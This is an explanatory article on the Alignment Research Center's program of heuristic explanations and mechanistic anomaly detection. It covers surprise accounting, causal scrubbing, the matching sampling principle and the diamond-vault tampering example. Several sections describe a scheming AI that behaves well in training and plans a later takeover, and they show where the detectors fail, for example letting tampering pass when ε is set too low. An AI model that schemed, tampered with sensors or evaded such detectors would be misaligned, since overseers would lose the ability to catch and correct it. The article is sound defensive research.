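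These properties concern the estimator's estimates of its own output, and Christiano and colleagues saw two problems with that. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule for such questions, without making the estimator any more reasonable. The properties also do little to determine which answers are right for simple inputs. They left open whether iterated estimation and error orthogonality rule out any estimators that already satisfy the second and third properties on the 2022 list.

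They then tried an objective version, which they called accuracy. An estimator is accurate if its errors average 0 over a specified collection of problems and are uncorrelated with certain easily calculated quantities, called predictors. The first of their two test problems was to estimate the average product of several jointly normal variables. They proved that calculating an accurate linear estimator for this problem is #P-hard, at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. They conjectured that every accurate estimator is infeasible to calculate. Approximate accuracy is feasible under certain assumptions, but they left the general case open.

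The other problem was to estimate the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of all the products formed by choosing one entry from each row and column. With three simple predictors, ordinary linear regression produced an accurate estimator, but it sometimes gave a negative answer for a matrix of positive numbers, whose permanent must be positive. A more natural estimator avoided this mistake but was not accurate. The authors concluded that the objective approach was unlikely to succeed and left open whether any formal version of unpredictable errors matches our intuitions about good estimates.

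### Does every surprising behavior have an explanation?

The explanation criterion assumes that good explanations exist. If some behavior had no good enough explanation, it would be trivially true that every good enough explanation of it mentions the diamond, and that it also mentions the weather, so the model would count as knowing everything.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects explanations to exist because of a principle from the mathematician Timothy Gowers that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11 percent of the digits of pi were 3s, mathematicians would expect somebody to find out why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which work on yes-or-no values and in which every step can be undone.

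A reversible circuit with 3n bits of input and output has a surprising property if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. A random output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we would expect about 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros to violate the property. When n is 10, this is about a thousand inputs, and the probability that none of them violates it is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones.

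The conjecture is that there is a fast program that takes a circuit and a string of advice, where the advice plays the role of a heuristic argument. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes the program accept, but for 99 percent of random circuits, no advice makes it accept. "Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the advice length grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.

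The program will sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible structure. Whether an input breaks the pattern then depends only on its last 2n bits. Of the 2ⁿ settings of these bits that end in n zeros, we would expect about one to break the pattern, and the probability that none does is about 37 percent. The program has to accept every circuit of this kind that has the property, so pointing out the untouched bits must be enough to make it accept, even when the circuit lacks the property. A heuristic argument in this setting therefore shows only that the property is plausible.

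ARC had already discarded two simpler versions of the conjecture. In the first, the surprising property was that a circuit with a single output bit always outputs 1. This is not surprising in the most natural collections of random circuits, since many of them always output the same value. A checking program could also succeed without advice by trying a few random inputs. In the second, the property was that a circuit with 2n input bits and n output bits never outputs all zeros. Trying random inputs does not work for this version, but the property is still unsurprising in those collections of random circuits. ARC settled on the reversible version, and would revise it too if someone found a trivial program that satisfied it. ARC thinks the conjecture probably still holds if the advice can be only slightly longer than the circuit.

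Changing 99 percent to 100 percent would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever the "yes" answers to a kind of question have short checkable proofs, the "no" answers do too. Most computer scientists think this claim is false. ARC suspects that its conjecture, if true, can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out a circuit that has the property by luck.

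The 99 percent in the conjecture could refer to all random circuits or only to those without the property. Hilton, a coauthor of the 2024 paper, accepted either reading. The two are nearly the same if random circuits almost never have the property. If random circuits often had it, the property would not be an outrageous coincidence, and Hilton thought that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* starts from a slightly weaker version and argues that, with one further assumption, it implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

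The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Neyman reported that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the reason a circuit had the property was obvious from looking at it. The conjecture predicts this, but a reason is hard to miss in a small circuit. The skeptical notes in *refuting NCP* suggest that the principle should hold for uninteresting reasons in many roughly compressible systems but fail in general. Hilton pointed out that some coincidences need no reason. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, and if each has a 1 percent chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck.

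Even a proof of the conjecture would not show that networks have the kind of explanation the criterion needs. The checking program could accept advice that describes no structure in the circuit, and ARC concedes that its formal statement is weaker than the idea behind it. The conjecture also implies only that the advice exists, and it may be very hard to find. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that a reader learns nothing from the code beyond the program's outputs. For this reason, ARC's *Mike's-Eye View* proposes watching a network during training and recording each new structure as it forms.

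The same post reports that cumulant propagation can estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, more efficiently than sampling. This result is an average over random weights, but trained weights are far from random. An estimator for a trained network would need arguments that describe what the network learned in training, and according to the post, ARC does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this type.

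## Measuring how much of the behavior an explanation accounts for

The explanation criterion counts only explanations that are good enough, so applying it requires a way to measure how good an explanation is. An argument that traces ten sensor readings back to one shared variable is clearly better than one that treats them as unrelated, but most comparisons are closer. Researchers have proposed several scores for testing explanations, though they did not design them to decide what a model knows. Each score can be high even when the explanation leaves out something important.

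### Surprise accounting

The score closest to the idea of a heuristic argument comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The score has two parts:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation

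The first part grows with each detail the explanation relies on that could have been different. The second grows with the amount of behavior the explanation still leaves to chance. A lower total is better. A list of all the network's results has a very large first part, and a vague remark has a very large second part.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. The top half passes them through a tree of seven AND and OR gates, the bottom half passes them through a similar tree, and a final gate combines the two results. The gates look randomly chosen, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

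Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each input, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits. Someone then notices that the final gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify because it could have been an AND. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE now carries about 0.415 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. Exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate where the original inputs enter, and in every later pair either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so specifying the pattern takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves tend toward opposite values. If we assume that the AND and OR gates are random, the correlation between partners is −1 at the inputs and halves at each of the next three layers. The correlation between the final gate's two inputs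 is therefore −0.125, which raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125.

Finally, every AND in one half is paired with an OR in the other. Specifying this takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. Swapping AND for OR and flipping both inputs flips a gate's output, so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two is therefore always TRUE, so no uncertainty remains.

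| What the explanation includes | Bits for the explanation | Bits left in the behavior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The OR gate and the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of all the gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then copying it in negated form, so no better explanation exists, except by chance. In general, ARC suggests comparing the total with the number of bits of selection that went into producing the behavior. If the two match, we have no reason to expect a better explanation.

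The same accounting favors the shared variable v in the vault's predictor. If the ten readings were unrelated, they would agree on about 35 percent of inputs, so each agreement carries about 1.5 bits of surprise and a thousand agreements carry about 1,520. An explanation that includes v removes all of this surprise. Even if it took 20 bits to describe each of the ten links from v to the readings, the links would add only 200 bits to the explanation.

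The score does not change smoothly with understanding. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates was most of the work of understanding the circuit, but it lowered the total by less than a tenth of a bit. The number of bits that each observation adds to the total also depends on judgment. Noticing the OR gate adds 1 bit only if AND and OR were the two options and were equally likely, and real networks rarely come with such a clear list of alternatives. In an October 2024 overview, the Alignment Research Center described surprise accounting as an informal framework "with many missing details."

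### Full understanding of very small networks

The Alignment Research Center has applied this accounting to tiny networks that it trained on simple tasks. *AlgZoo* defines fully understanding a network as estimating its accuracy from its structure, with a total surprise no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

The smallest example has 10 parameters. It takes two numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller one, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Its decision depends on a weighted difference of the two numbers, with different weights in different regions of the input space. ARC checked the signs and rough sizes of the parameters, which took 14 bits, and which weight was larger in each of four regions, which took 4 bits. Checking that the two weights are equal to within about one part in 2,000 in the other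 two regions took 22 bits. The total of about 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization behind the network, since training probably had to push those weights close together.

Checking every region in this way works only for small networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it spent substantial effort on has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. ARC found neurons in this network that hold the largest number so far, or the largest of the numbers when one is left out. Using this idea, it built a somewhat larger network by hand that reaches 99 percent accuracy. However, it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one, or use what it had learned to adequately estimate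 the trained network's accuracy.

This creates a problem for the explanation criterion. The weights of the 432-parameter network are good evidence that it keeps track of the largest number so far, and it seems natural to say that it does. But ARC has no explanation of the network's accuracy that meets its own standard, so nobody can check whether every good enough explanation mentions the largest number so far. A lower standard would make it possible to reach a verdict, but someone would have to decide what that standard should be.

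### Resampling what a hypothesis calls irrelevant

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at the AI safety organization Redwood Research introduced in 2022, is a way to test an explanation. A researcher states a hypothesis about which parts of the network matter for a behavior and what information each part carries. The researcher then runs the network on an input but replaces the activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from other, randomly chosen inputs. If, under the hypothesis, a part matters only because it carries one feature, the replacement comes from an input that has the same feature. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after these replacements.

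Suppose someone claims that the ten sensor predictions have nothing in common. Under this hypothesis, the researcher can give each prediction a value of v from a different random input. The predictions then agree on only about 35 percent of inputs rather than all of them. If the hypothesis is instead that the predictions all depend on v and nothing else, the researcher can scramble the rest of the network and the predictions still agree.

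Causal scrubbing detects false claims of irrelevance, but it doesn't penalize a hypothesis for calling too much relevant. The hypothesis that every activation matters leaves nothing to replace, so it gets a perfect score. The explanation criterion depends on what an explanation *must* mention, so it would have to combine causal scrubbing with a limit on the explanation's length.

The effects of omitted parts can also cancel out. If one part of the network raises a reading and another lowers it by the same amount, replacing both with activations from the same random input leaves the reading unchanged. A hypothesis that mentions neither part then gets a perfect score, even though removing only one of them would change the prediction.

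### The length and tightness of a proof

A proof about a network's accuracy can also be used to measure how well the proof's author understands the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2024 paper that ARC supported, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) on a simple numerical task, then wrote several proofs that its accuracy was at least a certain level.

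At one extreme, a proof can check every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. A network that reads four numbers from 0 to 63, for example, has about 17 million possible inputs. At the other extreme, a one-line proof can state that the accuracy is at least 0 percent. The proofs in between use structure inside the network, and those that use more of it are shorter for the same bound or give a tighter bound for the same length.

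The two extremes are equally unhelpful for the explanation criterion, because neither includes anything about what the network computes. What a proof has to include depends on how short and how tight we require it to be, and the score doesn't set those requirements.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) liked the connection between short proofs and insight but did not expect it to extend to large networks. A proof has to allow for every way in which parts of the network could interact, even when the interactions have nothing to do with the behavior. Suppose a hundred irrelevant parts each push an output up or down by 1. Together they could move it by 100, and a proof that doesn't examine them further has to allow for that. If their directions are unrelated, the typical total is only about 10. ARC therefore wrote a heuristic argument for the same network, estimating these errors instead of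 bounding them. Its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be wrong if the parts push in the same direction.

### Scores for attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer "Austin" through a replacement model made of artificial features. The features never reproduce the original model exactly, so for each text the method adds error nodes that contain whatever the features miss. Nobody knows what these nodes represent. Two scores measure how much the resulting graph depends on them.

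The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that we can trace through features back to the words of the text. The completeness score is less strict because it also counts nodes that are only partly explained. It averages the share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error node, with more weight for nodes that affect the output more.

Suppose the output gets 80 percent of its input from one feature and 20 percent from an error node. The feature gets half of its input from the words and half from another error node. Then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, of the influence traces back to the words, so the replacement score is 40 percent. The completeness score is about 67 percent, because it averages the 80 percent and the 50 percent with weights of 1 and 0.8.

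A high score means that features account for most of the computation on this text, but people may still have labeled those features incorrectly. The method also treats how strongly the model attends to each earlier word as fixed, so a graph with perfect scores could still leave out why the model attended to "Dallas". Each graph describes only one text, so omitting a mechanism that is inactive on that text does not lower the scores.

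### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a target that is easier to check than surprise accounting. Estimating a network's average output from N random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduced the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that a good explanation always makes it possible to estimate the average at least as accurately with the same amount of computation.

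In the first version, roughly, every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that takes the weights, an explanation, and a computing budget worth N runs of the network. For every setting of the weights, some explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the number of weights brings the estimator's squared error down to that of sampling with N inputs.

ARC found a loophole that let the explanation simply state the answer. ARC therefore split the network's input into two parts, a context and the rest, and required the estimator to predict the average output for a randomly chosen context. A short explanation cannot list the answers for a vast number of contexts, so it has to contain something that helps with most of them. In a more practical version, another program writes the explanation during training, with at most a fixed multiple of the computation used for training.

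ARC illustrates this last requirement with a network for which a simple heuristic argument predicts an average output of 0. Suppose we run the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and get 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator changes its estimate only for the inputs it has checked, so it returns 100/2ⁿ. If the true average is 1, the estimator needs an explanation of why the other inputs also give 1 to estimate it correctly.

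In another of ARC's examples, a circuit has 100 input bits and a true average output of 0.49, although a simple argument gives 0.5. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 settings. The explanation then needs to include the fact that the other ninety bits don't matter, and the estimator can run the 1,024 cases itself. The 49 percent is luck, so the explanation doesn't have to include it.

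Matching sampling is a modest standard for cases like this, where little structure remains to use. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks. For example, if a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, an estimator that uses this structure can estimate each probability separately, with a few million samples in total, and multiply the results. Sampling the disaster directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

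### ARC's program in 2026

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports ARC's success with cumulant propagation on random weights. It proves that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the method needs less computing than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, the number of neurons in each layer. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used a more common kind. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over amounts of computing spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer outputs.

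The result depends on the network being wide and shallow. The method breaks down as the number of layers grows, according to AIcrowd, which runs a contest with the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to improve it. ARC also has estimators that are competitive with sampling on several mathematical problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* lists intersections of random half-spaces, random logical formulas and random permanents.

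The Alignment Research Center (ARC) can leave the explanation empty for random instances, so these results test the estimator but not the explanations. Trained networks are much harder. For the 432-parameter network, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling at all, and it regards full understanding as harder still. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but not a complete solution, on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

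The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, the *Mike's-Eye View*, describes how the parts should eventually fit together. ARC would turn the structure it records during training into advice for an estimator, estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate. The overview also uses AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, to suggest what an explanation might look like. The rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce AlphaZero, but only by repeating its training. An explanation might be a series of programs that produce the same network, each longer than the one before but faster to run. The author calls many of these ideas half-baked and writes that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag."

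Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, describes the program as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second, riskier bet is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that if gradient descent can find a complicated network, a similar search can find its explanation. He puts the chance of this at less than 50 percent, and gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. He also thinks that if the program fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

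### A mechanism that is active on one input in two hundred

Suppose that, for every input in some set, the vault's predictor forecasts that all ten sensors will read "safe". On 99.5 percent of the inputs, it does so because v is "safe". On the other 0.5 percent, the diamond is gone and v is "not safe", but a separate variable t, which tracks tampering, makes the predictor forecast "safe" anyway. An explanation that mentions only v accounts for almost all of the behavior, but it omits t, the variable the vault's owner would most want to know about.

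If t is irrelevant under an explanation, causal scrubbing lets us replace t's value with its value from a random input. This changes the forecast on nearly all of the tampered inputs and none of the others, so it preserves about 99.5 percent of the behavior. A proof that the readings are all "safe" on at least 99 percent of inputs can also omit t, as can an attribution graph for any ordinary input.

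The result of surprise accounting depends on how many inputs we count. If the explanation gives each forecast of "safe" a probability of 99.5 percent, each forecast adds about 0.0072 bits of surprise. A thousand inputs add about 7 bits, which is probably fewer than it takes to describe t and its ten links to the readings, so the explanation with the lowest total leaves t out. For a million inputs, the surprise is about 7,200 bits, and the best explanation has to include t. The predictor is the same in both cases, so under the explanation criterion, whether it knows about tampering would depend on how many inputs we chose to count.

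The matching sampling principle has a similar threshold. Suppose a network outputs 1 when a hidden mechanism is active, which happens on 0.5 percent of inputs, and 0 otherwise. An estimator that leaves out the mechanism and returns 0 for the average output is off by 0.005. Its squared error is smaller than the expected squared error of sampling at budgets below 199 runs, because sampling will often miss the mechanism too. At larger budgets sampling is more accurate, so the estimator violates the principle, which requires it to match sampling at every budget. For a mechanism that is active on one input in a million, though, the omission first matters at a budget of about a million runs.

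### Explaining behavior that does not help performance

Raising the threshold would not help if the search for explanations did not cover the mechanism that matters. David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025, made this objection about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training because it plans to act differently later. He made it in a sequence of posts that ARC publicized on its blog.

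Some of a language model's behavior has no explanation inside the model. It continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually appear together in the training data, and any deeper reason lies in the history of American politics. Matolcsi calls this an empirical regularity, which an explanation should accept as a fact. But if an explanation may also accept as a fact that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, the explanation would miss scheming.

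The search also cannot try to explain everything in depth. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having a theory that connects them. A score that rewards deeper explanations would reward rediscovering gravity, which could take far more computing than training the model. The search has limited computing and has to use it on the right questions. ARC called this problem capacity allocation, and Matolcsi thought ARC had no plan for solving it.

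One reply was that gradient descent already solves the same problem. It determines which facts a model should memorize and which it should derive from more general ones, so a similar search for explanations should make the same choices. Matolcsi was not convinced, because gradient descent selects for performance, and a scheming model and an honest one can perform equally well in training. The search would have to explain scheming reliably, even though this adds nothing to the account of the model's performance, while leaving out the countless other details that also add nothing. One idea at ARC was to build a slow but reliable detector of catastrophic actions and explain why it rarely raises an alarm, which would focus the search on scheming. Matolcsi knew of no concrete plan for working backward from the detector to the relevant parts of the model.

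Christiano replied in 2026, after his return, that ARC no longer needs capacity allocation for this purpose and no longer plans to look for explanations of particular behaviors. Instead, one explanation, with about as many parameters as the model, would record all of the structure that training put into the model, and an estimator would use this explanation to answer typical questions about the model. The explanation could leave out the endless unstructured details, which the estimator would work out when given a larger computing budget. The explanation would include any scheme the model had learned, whether or not the scheme helped performance, because the scheme would be part of the model's structure.

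He also clarified which empirical regularities an explanation can take as given. ARC used to think it might have to accept some facts about computation without explanation, such as how many pawns a queen is worth in chess. Now it plans to accept only facts about the data, preferably simple ones, such as "Obama" following "Barack". The claim that a certain model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would not accept it without explanation.

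This answers the objection only if ARC can build such an explanation, and Christiano agrees that the change makes the program look much more ambitious. The change also complicates the explanation criterion, because the explanation no longer has to mention everything that matters to an answer. If the estimator needs more computation to work out that a plan involves tampering, the explanation may not mention tampering, and it is unclear whether the model should count as knowing about it.

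Christiano acknowledges that one must still choose which facts about the data to learn. He proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, arguing that gradient descent could not have taught the model anything else about its environment. ARC has not yet tested this and plans to do so once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with it.

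## How the criterion sorts real outcomes from tampered sensors

An explanation of why the vault's predictor forecasts a safe diamond could be useful even if no one could read it. In the Alignment Research Center post of November 2022, Christiano proposed finding that explanation on trusted inputs, where the diamond really stays in the vault, and then checking whether it also accounts for the forecast on a new plan. If it doesn't, the diamond may appear safe only because someone will tamper with the cameras. This check is the original form of mechanistic anomaly detection.

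Xu compared the idea to a factory in an interview with Filan (2023). The factory may not know every way a widget can be bad, but it can measure each widget and reject any that is several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Measuring the output would not help the vault's owner, because a good enough tampering plan leads to the same video as an honest one, so the check has to compare how the predictor arrives at the video. Unusual inputs can pass this check. A network that has learned to add might receive two numbers larger than any in its training data, but if it adds them with the same algorithm, nothing anomalous has happened.

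In the 2022 post, a function f gives each input a number, such as 1 if the predicted video shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't. On the trusted inputs, f varies around its average, E[f]. For a new input x*, the criterion depends on how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that account for the variation on the trusted inputs.

### Three thefts

Suppose the picture stays steady because the cameras pick up photons reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. Christiano applied this explanation to three thefts.

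In one example, a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The arrangement of atoms changes, but the picture stays the same because the robber noted what the diamond looked like and made a fake that reflects light in the same way, so the normal explanation doesn't apply.

In another case, the robber alters the camera feed. The explanation fails at a different step, because the picture no longer comes from photons reflected off anything on the pedestal.

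The last robber swaps the diamond for a replica that matches it down to the position of each atom. A shallow explanation, which assumes only that the arrangement of atoms stays the same, still applies after the swap. In a deeper explanation, the arrangement stays the same because the atoms sit in a deep potential well and return to their places after small disturbances. This doesn't explain the match after the swap, which was an enormous disturbance that happened to leave the arrangement unchanged. So whether the criterion treats the replica as the original diamond depends on how deep the explanation is.

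Christiano thought it might be impossible to steal the diamond while it stays on camera for the normal reason. If so, he suggested, one could define "not stealing the diamond" as any action that keeps it on camera for the normal reason. The wording ultimately didn't matter to him, because he was concerned with realistic situations in which people appear to be safe.

These verdicts are about events in the vault, but the check applies to the predictor's computation. It gives the same verdicts only if that computation treats the events differently. If the predictor forecasts the video without using the fact that the sensors were tampered with, the check can't detect the tampering.

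### Choosing which explanations have to cover the new input

The simplest check would be to find the best explanation on the trusted inputs and see whether it applies to the new one. The trouble is that the best explanation may itself include tampering. Even if nobody tampered with anything in the training examples, tampering may still have had some probability of occurring there, and a complete account of the predictor would include it. Christiano's procedure allows for this:

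1. Find an explanation of why the diamond so often appears safe on the trusted inputs.
2. Choose a number ε that is larger than the share of these appearances that could have a bad cause.
3. Consider every sub-explanation, meaning the explanation with some of its mechanisms left out, that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect. ARC calls these "plausibly good".
4. When the diamond appears safe on a new input, find the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for the least of this. If it leaves the appearance unexplained, flag the input.

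The procedure doesn't require knowing which mechanisms are bad. If all the bad mechanisms together account for less than ε, then the set of all good mechanisms accounts for at least 1 − ε, so it is one of the plausibly good sub-explanations. That set can't account for an appearance that tampering produced, so the procedure flags every such input. It may also flag plans that involve no tampering.

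In the simplest setting, separate mechanisms can make the diamond appear safe, and only one is responsible each time. For example, the diamond might appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because the vault stops a thief, or because of tampering. A sub-explanation can omit a mechanism whose share of the effect is at most ε, and the procedure flags exactly the inputs whose mechanism can be omitted. The table gives the share of the effect that each combination of mechanisms covers, for two mixes of trusted inputs.

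| Mechanisms kept | Mix A: 60%, 39.5%, 0.5% | Mix B: 99.1%, 0.4%, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 60% | 99.1% |
| Stopped theft | 39.5% | 0.4% |
| Tampering | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| No theft and stopped theft | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| No theft and tampering | 60.5% | 99.6% |
| Stopped theft and tampering | 40% | 0.9% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

With mix A and an ε of 1 percent, two combinations reach the required 99 percent: all three mechanisms, and the pair without tampering. The procedure then sorts plans as the owner wants. It passes a plan that stops a thief, because both combinations include stopped thefts, and it flags a plan that tampers, because one combination omits tampering.

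Mix B has very few robberies. With the same ε, "no theft" is enough by itself, so the procedure flags the honest defense as well as the tampering. No other ε would fix this, because catching the tampering requires an ε of at least 0.5 percent, and any such ε also lets a sub-explanation omit the stopped thefts, whose share is only 0.4 percent. An ε of 0.45 percent would be worse, because the procedure would flag the honest defense and pass the tampering.

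The owner can also set ε too low. With mix A and an ε of 0.1 percent, only the full set of mechanisms reaches 99.9 percent. That set includes tampering, so the procedure passes a plan that tampers. The guarantee holds only if ε is larger than the share of bad causes. On real data, someone has to estimate that share for kinds of tampering nobody has noticed.

On the same trusted inputs, the procedure can catch tampering when, under the explanation criterion, the predictor doesn't know about it. An explanation is good enough here if it covers at least 1 − ε of the effect. With mix A and an ε of 1 percent, one good enough explanation omits tampering, so the predictor doesn't know about tampering under the criterion, and the procedure can catch it for the same reason. With an ε of 0.1 percent, the predictor does know about tampering under the criterion, and the procedure treats tampering as normal.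 The criterion would credit the predictor with knowing that a particular plan involves tampering only if it were applied to a set of inputs in which such plans are common.

### Too many mechanisms

ARC noted that the procedure can raise false alarms on ordinary inputs. Suppose ε is one in a billion, and the diamond's steady appearance comes from a billion equally important mechanisms, each a different kind of object permanence (the tendency of objects to stay where they are). On some input, the diamond appears safe because of one particular kind. A sub-explanation can omit that kind and still cover enough of the effect, so the procedure can't distinguish this input from tampering. The same is true for every other kind, so in this example the procedure would flag every ordinary input.

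Each mechanism that a sub-explanation can omit on its own has a share of at most ε, so together these mechanisms have a share of at most ε times the number of mechanisms. False alarms on ordinary inputs are therefore rare if ε is much smaller than one divided by the number of mechanisms. ARC considered these false alarms mild and manageable. It suggested making ε smaller and asking the AI system for plans whose reasons for success occur about as often as they do in the trusted data.

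The procedure also needs a limit on what a sub-explanation can omit. ARC wanted choosing a sub-explanation to resemble picking terms from a sum. If a sub-explanation could pick out individual cases, some sub-explanation would cover everything except any given new input, and the procedure would flag every new input.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the Alignment Research Center post, asked whether the detector was really a second AI system, which might need a third to watch it. Christiano replied that finding an explanation and finding a sub-explanation that misses the new input are both problems in NP, meaning that a program can quickly check a proposed answer. The system that searches for answers therefore needs less trust. However, the program can only confirm that a proposed sub-explanation misses the new input, not that none exists, so a search that failed to find one could let tampering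 through.

### The normal reason, for any reason

Xu divided the problem by whether new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. If they do, he thought it acceptable to flag every mechanism that has never appeared before. Suppose an AI system has behaved well on a million trusted inputs. If it tended to misbehave much more often than once in a million inputs, it would probably have done so already. New harmless mechanisms should be about as rare, so false alarms should also occur about once in a million inputs, and more data would lower that rate. This argument assumes that the million inputs contain no bad behavior.

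The criterion is harder to apply to new situations. Filan asked about an AI system that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over, after training that only reached day 40. Xu thinks any explanation of its good behavior must include the step "the check for day 50 has always come out negative". On day 50 this step is false, so the detector flags the change even if no one knows what the system is about to do. But the same rule would flag a harmless system that had only seen dates before 2024 when it first received a later one.

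The false alarm in mix B has the same cause. A defense that is rare or absent in the trusted data is a new mechanism, and the owner wants the vault to invent new defenses. Filan's example was the devil demanding a game of chess as the only way to keep the diamond safe, when all the earlier defenses had involved building walls. Xu agreed that the chess game was probably a different mechanism. He wanted the diamond to be in the vault for any reason, but to appear on camera for the normal reason.

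One way to get this would be to run the check only on the model that predicts a plan's results, ignoring how the AI system came up with the plan. Xu did not find this very plausible, because the separate predictor would have to be as good at forecasting as whatever the planner uses internally. This approach also would not solve the problem from mix B, since "the vault stops the thief" is a step in the forecast itself.

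ARC had three reasons to continue despite this problem. A system limited to familiar mechanisms could still do things no human could, including carrying out plans too complicated for people to follow. For some uses, such as catching a system that turns against its operators, it might be enough to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people review it. Most importantly, ARC had an idea for how to fix the problem.

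### The camera and the pressure plate

With only one sensor, nothing in the data distinguishes "the diamond is safe" from the other events that lead to a good reading. The fix is to use two sensors, the camera and the pressure plate from Christiano's smaller example, and look for the latest cause they share. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if the vault stops a thief, the diamond is safe, and this causes both good readings. If a robber tampers with the sensors, the effects reach the camera and the plate by separate routes that don't pass through "the diamond is safe".

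In Xu's example, the diamond is present in half of the training cases, so each sensor reads "good" half of the time. Like the ten readings that copy v, the two sensors are correlated: both read "good" in 50 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent if they were unrelated. Now suppose that each sensor also reads "good" by mistake in 1 percent of the cases where the diamond is missing, independently of the other. Mistakes then make up about 1 percent of each sensor's good readings, but double mistakes make up only about one in ten thousand of the cases where both read "good". An explanation that has to cover 99.9 percent of the joint readings must include the diamond but can omit the double mistakes.

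A sub-explanation must still cover 1 − ε of the cases in which both sensors look good on the trusted inputs. It must now also account for the camera's reading and the plate's reading on the new input, each separately. Among the sub-explanations that meet both conditions, the procedure finds the one that accounts least for the two readings occurring together.

Suppose a robber has tampered with both sensors. A sub-explanation can account for each sensor's reading separately by including the links from tampering to the camera and from tampering to the plate. It can omit the link from variation in tampering to the covariance between the sensors, because tampering was rare on the trusted inputs and this link contributed almost nothing there. Without that link, the sub-explanation doesn't account for the two readings occurring together, so the procedure flags the plan.

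Suppose the vault has stopped a thief with a new defense. Any explanation of the camera's reading must include the link from the defense to "the diamond is safe". Every allowed sub-explanation must also include the link from variation in the diamond's safety to the covariance between the sensors, because that link accounts for nearly all of the joint readings on the trusted inputs. Every allowed sub-explanation therefore accounts for the joint reading, and the plan passes.

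In mix B, this repair removes the false alarm and still catches the tampering if the trusted data also include cases where the diamond is visibly gone. Without such cases the readings never vary, so there is no covariance to explain. The repair doesn't help when ε is too small. At 0.1 percent, for example, the link from tampering to the covariance accounts for too much of the effect to be left out, and tampering passes as before. A robber's decision to tamper is also a shared cause of both readings, and the procedure can ignore it only because it is rare.

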